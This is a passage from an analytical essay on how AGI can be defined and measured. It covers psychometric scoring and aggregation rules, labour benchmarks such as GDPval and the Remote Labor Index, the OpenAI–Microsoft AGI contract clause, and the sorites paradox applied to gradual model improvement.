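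Generality has only two categories, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the classification, in which the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are Virtuoso Narrow AI. Language models are Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only the narrow rating, which gives the false impression that Morris and colleagues did not place language models at any level of AGI.

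Competent AGI is the level that best matches what people usually mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues said no public system had reached it, and according to Todd, they still held that view in a 2025 update.

To find a new system's level, an examiner would list cognitive tasks, rank the system among people skilled at each one, and take the level it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues described what future benchmarks would need to be like but didn't supply the list of tasks. They also didn't define "most". A system that reaches the median on 60% of tasks is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means at least 90%.

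Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise the use of only two categories of generality, because generality comes in degrees. They propose a scale from G.0, for a system that can't do anything, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo is at G.1 because it plays a single game. A Waymo self-driving car is at G.2 because driving combines several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and much more capable model, are both at G.3 because they work across several different domains. A G.4 system must work across most human cognitive domains.

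This is an improvement, since a Go program and a self-driving car would presumably both count as narrow under the older scheme. But the new scale still doesn't separate ChatGPT-3.5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also has no step between "the majority" and "all", although most current arguments about AGI concern systems in that gap. Morris and colleagues did think of intelligence as continuous, and the two categories are a simplification, but people quote the simplified table.

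### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from psychology. For over a century, psychologists have given people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at imagining how a sheet of paper folds, so both skills count as visual processing. Researchers developed Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from this work. It divides cognition into broad abilities and many narrower ones, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

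The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
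| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
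| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The examiner gets these figures by adding up marks for narrower abilities. GPT-5's 4 for retrieval, for instance, is 4 out of 6 for fluency plus 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. The zero for long-term storage means GPT-5 couldn't do things like recall yesterday's conversation or apply a formatting rule that a colleague explained earlier in the week.

Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost only three points. With perfect on-the-spot reasoning and no other changes, GPT-5 would score 60%. Many people concluded from GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 that something fundamental had changed, but those results could account for only a small improvement on this scale.

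In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several more capable models by then. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with a good harness, especially on memory, but highly doubted it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, since some missing abilities are hard to write a test for.

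### What to do with a zero

Adding up ten equally weighted marks is the same as averaging them. A decathlon works in a similar way, because a good javelin throw can make up for a slow 1,500 metres. A driving test doesn't, because no amount of skill at parking makes up for going through a red light. Whether AGI is more like a decathlon or a driving test makes a large difference to the published results:

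| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine perfect abilities and one at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Abilities with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging lets any ability make up for any other at a fixed rate. Planning and musical judgement are worth one point each, so a system that cannot plan could make up the lost point by learning to tell which of two notes is higher. The average is therefore a strange measure of general intelligence, but it is a reasonable way to record progress, which GPT-5 clearly made.

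Using the minimum score means that nothing can make up for a missing ability. The minimum is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though GPT-4 had four zeros and GPT-5 only one. Counting the abilities above a bar, which is close to what Morris and colleagues do with tasks, does show the change, but it doesn't measure how far below the bar the other abilities fall.

The geometric mean is a compromise that multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a high score can partly make up for a low one but not for a zero. GPT-5 still gets zero overall because it scores zero for memory storage. If it earned one mark out of ten there, its overall score would rise to 49%, so the result depends heavily on one examiner's decision about one mark.

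Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say that a system scoring 90% but lacking long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which sounds much more like an argument for the minimum than for the average.

"A Definition of AGI" both averages scores across abilities and requires every ability to be perfect, because it counts a system as AGI only at an average of 100%. All the rules agree at that score. Below it, the average serves as a measure of progress, but people may treat it as a test of whether a system is AGI. A company could announce that its model is "90% AGI" even if the model retains nothing about its customers from one day to the next. GPT-5's score of 57% also doesn't mean that it was more than halfway to AGI in a sense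 useful for forecasting, since the remaining points may be much harder to gain.

One problem with the minimum score is that it depends on how finely the examiner divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues mark 47 narrower abilities separately, and GPT-5 got zero on 18 of them. Even broader categories could remove its only zero among the ten main abilities. Burnell and colleagues, for example, treat memory as one faculty that includes knowledge of the world, which GPT-5 had plenty of. If they averaged the tasks within that faculty, GPT-5 would get a mediocre score for memory instead of a zero.

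A minimum rule can also exclude most people. If the standard were the human median on each of ten abilities, and the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and scores that follow a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would pass. A system that met this standard would therefore do something most adults can't.

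Disability makes the same problem more obvious. A blind historian might get no marks for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Long-term memory seems different because so many other abilities depend on it. A historian who couldn't retain anything she read would soon struggle to do her work. So it would be more sensible to require a minimum for some abilities than for all of them.

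*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a more flexible minimum rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes a system's worst result in each family. To reach a level, the system must pass a threshold in every family, but the thresholds can differ between families. An examiner could set most thresholds at what nearly all adults can do, and a few higher. Taking the worst result is risky because a single faulty test could keep a system from reaching a level, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found that faulty tests are common.

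Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses is partly an empirical question. Language models already work around their poor long-term memory by keeping very long texts in their input, and they search the web to avoid inventing facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation, strain the model's attention and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. If they are right, a system that relies on notes should fall further behind people as projects get longer. If it keeps pace with people over several weeks, its score of zero for memory would be a poor guide to what it can do.

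### Objections to the score

Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, and this is the most serious doubt about the framework. Repeating a list of digits in reverse is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind at once, whereas a language model has the whole list in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, which probably shows less about their memory than the same result would about a person's.

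Speed is especially hard to compare between people and models, because a model's response time depends partly on the company's computers and the internet connection, while a person's reaction time depends on her nervous system. Burnell and colleagues therefore leave speed out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also left it out, GPT-5 would have scored 60%.

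The groups of abilities may not carry over to machines either. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for tasks such as supplying the missing letter in "do_r", because it processes text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. Almost anyone who can write a clear paragraph can fill in that letter. Psychologists can infer one skill from the other only because the two go together in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that the long history of human testing provides established procedures, but points out that this doesn't show the tests measure the same property in a machine.

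Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one can't disguise a weakness in another. They also advise examiners to reword questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. Rewording wouldn't help with the list of digits, because the model would have the reworded list in its input too.

The equal weights are easier to criticise. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose them to emphasise breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. If those three counted as one ability, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 65%. If long-term storage counted double instead, and the other nine shared the remaining 80%, it would fall to 51%. But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead.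 The weights also don't affect which systems get 100%, as long as every ability has a weight above zero. They matter most when two systems have different strengths, because they may largely determine which system gets the higher total.

The scores also depend on the examiner's judgement, because *A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks and gives examples but doesn't provide a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the descriptions are clear enough for anyone to grade a system, and that readers can decide whether a grader has been reasonable. They see the lack of fixed questions as an advantage because examiners can use the best tests available at the time, rather than a benchmark that every system has mastered. But scores from different examiners are hard to compare. If one gives a model 70% and another gives its successor 74%, the difference may come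 from the examiners rather than the models.

Hendrycks and colleagues also have not shown how a sample of well-educated adults would do on the same tasks, so nobody knows whether the average graduate would score 95% or 75%. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people.

### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues published a framework in March 2026 that addresses several of these objections. It includes a human baseline, and it keeps the results for the ten faculties separate, so it needs no weights. They also want independent auditors to check both the tasks and the results. Morris and Shane Legg worked on both this framework and *Levels of AGI*.

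An examiner still has to combine many task scores into one result for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest either aggregating the scores or using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together. With either method, a system that knows a great deal about the world but can't remember any particular event could get a middling result for memory. Anyone who has to decide whether the system is AGI, such as a regulator, must still turn the ten results into a yes or a no.

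A regulator who took the lowest result at face value would tend to underestimate the system's weakest faculty, because the lowest of several uncertain results is likely to be one that came out too low. Suppose a system is exactly at the human median on all ten faculties, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of five percentile points. Its lowest measured result would, on average, be about eight points below the median through measurement error alone. Burnell and colleagues ask for an estimate of the uncertainty around every result, and a minimum rule needs to take that uncertainty into account.

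They also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate. The maximum depends on a single exceptional person, and another sample of the same size might not include anyone like her.

The profiles that Burnell and colleagues have published so far are of hypothetical systems. To fill the gaps they had found in existing tests, they announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and the organisers promised results on 1 June. Entrants could try their tests on leading AI models, but the competition was meant to design tests, not to produce an official profile of any model. A representative sample of adults would have to take the winning tests too before anyone could draw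 up such a profile.

Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system whose profile shows a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Someone would have to check this, for example by testing whether systems that score low on planning do worse on long projects. If they don't, that is a reason to doubt either the test or the assumption that machines need the faculty in the way people do.

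### One claim under six kinds of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) tested how much the verdict on whether a system is AGI depends on the definition. It sorted definitions of AGI into five types by what they measure, and added a sixth position that rejects any single definition. It then applied all six to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025 and didn't quote anyone directly.

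| Type of definition | Result for the claim |
|---|---|
| Better performance than people on a set of tasks | Can pass, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing paid workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of AGI | Fails: the systems were Emerging, not Competent |
| Human psychological tests | Fails, largely because of long-term memory |
| Learning new skills efficiently | Fails: the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
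| No single definition | Refuses to give a yes or a no |

The definition based on performance and the one based on psychological tests can both use a well-educated adult as the standard, but they combine results differently. The first requires the system to beat the adult on many tasks, while the second, from Hendrycks and colleagues, requires it to match the adult on all ten abilities. Someone who says that a model "beats a well-educated adult" may therefore be applying a much easier standard while implying that the model meets the harder one.

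The audit is weak evidence for anything more precise. One person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would reach the same results. Some of the scores are debatable. For example, definitions based on psychological tests got the highest mark for being testable, which seems generous when Hendrycks and colleagues leave so much to the grader's judgment.

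The evidence in the audit also dates from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has since reported 95% for Astra on ARC-AGI-2, so the 24% in the table is no longer evidence against the best systems. Anyone who repeated the audit for Astra would have to reassess learning efficiency and would need someone to grade the model on all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, starting with whether it can remember information from a week earlier.

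## Definitions by paid work and profit

The audit of six kinds of definition left open whether AI can replace paid workers, because it included no evidence about jobs. Some evidence exists, but it is only useful once the meaning of a work-based definition is settled. The best-known such definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but doesn't explain any of these terms. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work.

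### The words in the charter

"Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a system that needs constant steering, but human workers aren't fully autonomous either. A junior accountant gets instructions in the morning, and her manager checks the accounts before they go out. The charter sets no limit on supervision, but a tester could count the minutes of supervision a system needs for each hour of work and compare them with what a person in the same job needs.

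"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation that is slightly worse than a professional's but takes ten seconds and costs two cents outperforms it on speed and cost. The word also seems to exclude ties, but researchers often count ties as successes in published results.

"Most" is harder to apply because work has to be counted in some unit. Suppose a small clinic is the whole economy, and an AI system outperforms the receptionist at all of her work but can't do anyone else's.

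| Task | Worker | Hours a week | Weekly wages | Does the system do it better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering messages | Receptionist | 16 | $400 | Yes |
| Booking appointments | Receptionist | 16 | $400 | Yes |
| Sending bills | Receptionist | 8 | $200 | Yes |
| Treating patients | Doctor | 20 | $2,000 | No |
| Running the clinic | Manager | 10 | $500 | No |

The system outperforms people at 60% of the work measured by tasks and 57% measured by hours, but only 33% measured by jobs and 29% measured by wages. It is AGI if "most" refers to tasks or hours, but not if it refers to jobs or wages. The share of tasks is especially easy to manipulate. If the examiner splits "treating patients" into ten tasks, it falls from 60% to 21%.

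Automation changes the price of the work it takes over, which complicates using wages to measure how much "economically valuable" work a system does. If the clinic replaces the receptionist with $50 worth of AI a week, the system accounts for 2% of the $2,550 the clinic now spends on work. If the system then learns to treat patients for another $100, it does four of the five tasks, which used to cost $3,000 out of $3,500. At the new prices, those tasks make up only 23% of the work, and the manager accounts for the rest. As AI gets better at a kind of work, that work gets cheaper, and a larger share of the remaining spending goes to whatever people still do. Measured at current prices, a system might never do "most" of the valuable work, however capable it became.

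The price doesn't have to fall that far. If a single company controlled the technology, it could charge the clinic $900 for the receptionist's work, and the same system's work would then be much more "valuable" than in a competitive market.

One solution is to value all work at the prices people paid before automation, but a fixed list of work goes out of date. Most people worked on farms in 1800, so at 1800 prices, machines that are not AGI took over most of the valuable work long ago. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Remote Labor Index* that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved on to. They expect that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having overfitted to it, could probably learn the new jobs too. The ability to learn new jobs would be better evidence of generality than a share of this year's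 wages.

### Stricter wordings in surveys

Forecasters have tried to avoid some of these problems. The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This wording defines "outperform", and because it covers every task, nobody has to choose how to weight them. But a single task where humans keep an advantage is enough to delay the milestone indefinitely. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term but set a much lower standard, a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

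Researchers answering the newer surveys are told to consider whether automation is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it. That instruction also applied to the question about the full automation of labour, for which the median answer was 2116. The time firms need to install machines should therefore explain less of the 69-year gap between the two dates than it seems to, unless respondents ignored the instruction.

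The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, uses a definition that requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that beat only 80% of professionals in each of these occupations would not meet this definition, but it might well meet OpenAI's, depending on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give dates many years apart for the two definitions while assuming the same rate of AI progress.

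### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, tests AI directly on paid work. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They chose 44 occupations in which most of the work is digital and which contribute heavily to total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a price list. An expert needs about seven hours for a typical task.

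For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and an expert. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, which could reveal which work was the AI's. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, give a top score of 74% in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra. These percentages all count ties as well as wins. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort scored 71% but won only 50% of comparisons and tied 21%, so whether it "outperformed" the experts depends on how one counts ties.

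The paper also has a simple calculation that shows why autonomy matters so much. If a professional checks the model's work and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task, and a professional needed 109 minutes to check its work. The work had a 39% chance of being good enough. If it wasn't, the professional had to do the task herself, which took 404 minutes. The expected total was 360 minutes, so using the model made the work only 1.12 times faster, although GPT-5 by itself was 90 times faster than a person.

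If w rose to 85%, roughly GPT-5.5's score, and checking time stayed the same, the work would be 2.3 times faster. Even a model that never failed would make it only about 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking. To gain much more than that, people would have to leave some answers unchecked. There was good reason to check GPT-5's answers, because graders rated about 3% of its losing ones as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

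GDPval is also easier than most office work because its instructions contain everything the worker needs to know. When the researchers shortened the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The test leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge. The 44 occupations it covers earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages, so even a perfect score would not settle whether a system can do "most" paid work.

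### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, along with the clients' instructions and files, and kept 240 projects. One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of the product. On average the projects had taken people 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

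Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the instructions equally well and would be accepted by a reasonable client. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Common problems were amateurish quality and incomplete work, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

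Manus's results are a real example of the clinic problem. It completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more than Grok's. Mazeika and colleagues also track what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of completing the same 240 projects using the cheapest method that works for each, human or AI. They compare everything with the original human prices, which avoids the problem of work losing its value as soon as a machine can do it.

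The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all of the AI's work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who rejected everything without examining it would have agreed 100% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported a new top score of 16.1% in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals for these scores and no result for Astra. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for Fable 5 would be about 11% to 21%, still far above the scores at launch.

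Part of the increase comes from a better harness. The original agents had an hour and $30 for each project, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, $150, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work before submission. This setup tests the model's abilities more fairly, but it makes comparison with the launch scores misleading. An automated judge would have made the increase look even larger. One tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The judge had trouble using the professional software, so it could miss faults that a client would find on opening the files.

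### Two tests, one model

The same models get wildly different scores on the two tests:

| Model | GDPval: as good as the expert or better | Remote Labor Index: acceptable to a client |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |

The kind of output probably explains much more of the gap of almost 80 points than the settings, which differ somewhat between the columns. GDPval mainly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D models, video, music and design because it uses projects whose results evaluators can see or hear in a web browser. It leaves out back-end programming, which AI does relatively well. Models also had to use substitutes for standard programs such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the test's Linux desktops.

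Brand and Burnham also suggest that the Remote Labor Index is more realistic because clients had commissioned the work, whereas experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test. The difference in task length, 29 hours against GDPval's seven, may not explain the difference in results. Models do worse on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. A model that finishes hours of coding work in minutes can fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional.

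Neither test is a random sample of paid work, so neither can show whether a system does "most" of it. As a rough illustration, suppose all work resembled either GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, and count ties as successes. GPT-5.5 would then succeed at more than half of all work only if at least 56% of it resembled GDPval. No one has measured that share, and much real work resembles neither test. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on such tests would mean people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, without AI replacing whole jobs. That seems right for tests in which one set of instructions contains all the necessary information and nobody asks for changes.

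### What economic statistics could add

Figures for employment, wages, prices and productivity reflect whole jobs, including the meetings, awkward clients and office politics that benchmarks leave out. If AI did most paid work well, firms would eventually pay less in wages for the same output, and many services would probably become cheaper. Training a system to pass a particular test could not easily explain these changes.

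Patwardhan and colleagues call such figures lagging indicators, because electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy after their invention. A hospital that could automate its billing today would still have to choose a supplier, move its records and satisfy its regulator. A lack of visible effects in the first year or two is therefore weak evidence of what a system can do. It would be stronger evidence after ten years in which anyone could buy the system cheaply.

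Labor statistics can also change before AI outperforms anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7%, and clients began to choose freelancers less by education, experience and ratings and more by hourly rate. Yet in February 2026 the best system could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Perhaps clients did some simple jobs themselves with a chatbot, which would require a useful tool but not one that could replace a freelancer.

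Layoff counts are ambiguous too. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That count may include cuts that firms would have made anyway and miss cuts that firms made because of AI without saying so. Some of AI's value also never appears as spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI gives Americans $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Much of that could come from work that used to cost money and is now almost free, as in the clinic example.

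### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's website later explained that its non-profit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, as defined in its charter, and that Microsoft's licences wouldn't cover such a system. OpenAI's board could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by applying a definition that had no test.

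According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The companies hadn't published the agreement, so the figure comes only from that report.

Profit is much easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures something else. Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2022 by selling oil, without AGI. A company with a true AGI might earn very little if four competitors had one too, because competition would push down the price. OpenAI also needed only the *ability* to generate the money, so somebody would have had to forecast sales, costs and competitors' prices. The two companies would have had opposite reasons to argue about the forecast,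 because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would have applied the profit figure, the charter's wording or something else.

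On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it is fairly safe to infer that the AGI clause has ended, because the terms now depend on dates and a cap, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both read the wording that way.

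The companies had reasons to renegotiate besides the problem of testing for AGI. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and according to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the related cloud deal. Courts also manage to apply vague terms such as "reasonable care", largely by giving the decision to someone neutral. The expert panel might have worked similarly, but it apparently never had a claim to judge.

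In the clause, a lot of money depended on a vague term. The profit test gave the companies something to count, but it measured profit rather than AGI. The panel would still decide whether a system was AGI, but the answer would depend on the experts' judgement. Dates avoid both problems because they don't depend on whether AGI has been reached. When Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, none of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft seem to have depended on whether he was right.

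## Why gradual progress leaves no sharp line

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with dates in their contract because they only needed to know when payments and licences would end. Someone who wants to know whether a system is AGI can't use a date instead. If AI improves in small steps, she also faces an ancient puzzle that seems to prove that no amount of improvement could produce AGI.

### From heaps to models

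One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain can't turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains aren't a heap, nor are three, and repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains aren't a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap".

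Suppose a company saves a thousand versions of a model, each very slightly better than the one before. Version 1 can barely finish a sentence, and version 1,000 does every kind of mental work as well as a good professional.

- Version 1 is not AGI.
- If a version is not AGI, then the next version, which is only very slightly better, is not AGI either.
- Therefore, version 1,000 is not AGI.

The same reasoning works backwards. If version 1,000 is AGI, and a tiny loss of ability never stops a system from being AGI, then version 1 is AGI too. Because the reasoning leads to opposite conclusions, it is no reason to doubt that AGI is possible, but its mistake is surprisingly hard to find.

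The puzzle arises only when there are clear cases at both ends and small steps between them. Companies usually release models in bigger steps, as GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 showed. If one release were clearly not AGI and the next clearly were, nobody would need to find the line between them. But developers save many intermediate versions during training, and the puzzle would still apply to those.

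### Four ways to reject the premise

Version 1 is clearly not AGI, and the reasoning is valid in ordinary logic, so most philosophers who work on vagueness reject the premise that a slight improvement never makes the difference. But rejecting it seems to mean that some slight improvement does turn a system that is not AGI into one that is. The main theories of vagueness differ on how to resolve this, and on how to classify a middle version, such as version 600, when people who know everything about it still disagree over whether it is AGI.

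Epistemicists, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson, accept that there is a sharp line. Perhaps version 611 is not AGI and version 612 is. They hold that the way people use the word determines where the line is, but in too complex a way for anyone to work out. Someone who calls version 612 AGI is right only by luck, since she would have said the same about 611. On this view, version 600 either is AGI or isn't, but nobody can know which. Even supporters admit that this is hard to believe, and it is harder to believe for AGI because people use the term in such varied ways. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It would be surprising if such varied usage picked out one version in a thousand.

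Supervaluationists think the word "AGI" has many acceptable sharpenings, which are precise definitions that fit the way people use it, and that none is uniquely correct. Suppose these sharpenings put the first AGI anywhere from version 500 to version 750. On this view, a claim is true if it is true on every sharpening, so version 800 is AGI and version 400 is not. "Version 600 is AGI" is neither true nor false. The premise about slight improvements is false, because every sharpening has a first AGI. An odd consequence, which counts against the view, is that some version is the first AGI even though it isn't true of any particular version that it is the first.

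Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees. If "this version is not AGI" loses a thousandth of its truth with every version, then "version 600 is AGI" is about 0.6 true. Under a standard rule, an if–then statement falls short of full truth by the amount of truth lost from its first half to its second. Each step of the argument, "if this version is not AGI, then the next version is not AGI", is therefore 0.999 true. That is why every step looks fine, even though the losses add up over a thousand steps and make the conclusion completely false.

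Calling it 0.6 true that version 600 is AGI fits the feeling that it is sort of AGI, but it is hard to explain where the number comes from. A test score can't supply it, such as GPT-5's 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a degree of ability is not a degree of truth. A man who is 57% as tall as the tallest man on record is about 1.55 metres tall, and few people would call it 57% true that he is tall. Nor does 0.6 mean a 60% chance, since someone who knew every fact about version 600 could still give that answer.

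Contextualists think the standard for AGI shifts during a conversation. Someone comparing two neighbouring versions uses a standard that treats them alike, so each step is true when she considers it, but no single standard makes all the steps true. The philosopher Diana Raffman also predicted that when people going through such a series in order finally switch to the other word, they become willing to apply it to several earlier cases where they had just refused to use it.

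Similarly, in February 2026 the blog post *AGI is Here* announced that AGI had arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but added that the declaration should perhaps have come earlier, with Opus 4, GPT-5 or the coding tool Claude Code. Critics complain that contextualism explains why people fall for the argument but doesn't show what is wrong with it when nobody is going through the series. In practice, though, contextualism sensibly allows an employer and a security agency to give different answers about version 600 without either being wrong.

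### Doubt that testing can remove

None of these theories lets an examiner find the line by running more tests. But more testing can settle many other doubtful cases, though not version 600. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. For example, a boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. Similarly, a model that finishes 3 of 10 runs is a relative borderline case for a 50% reliability bar, because more runs would show whether it meets the bar.

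People sometimes conclude too early that a boundary doesn't exist. A snake's tail, for example, looks continuous with its body but begins where the rib cage ends. More testing could probably resolve some of the present doubt about whether Astra is AGI, because several of the proposed tests remain untried.

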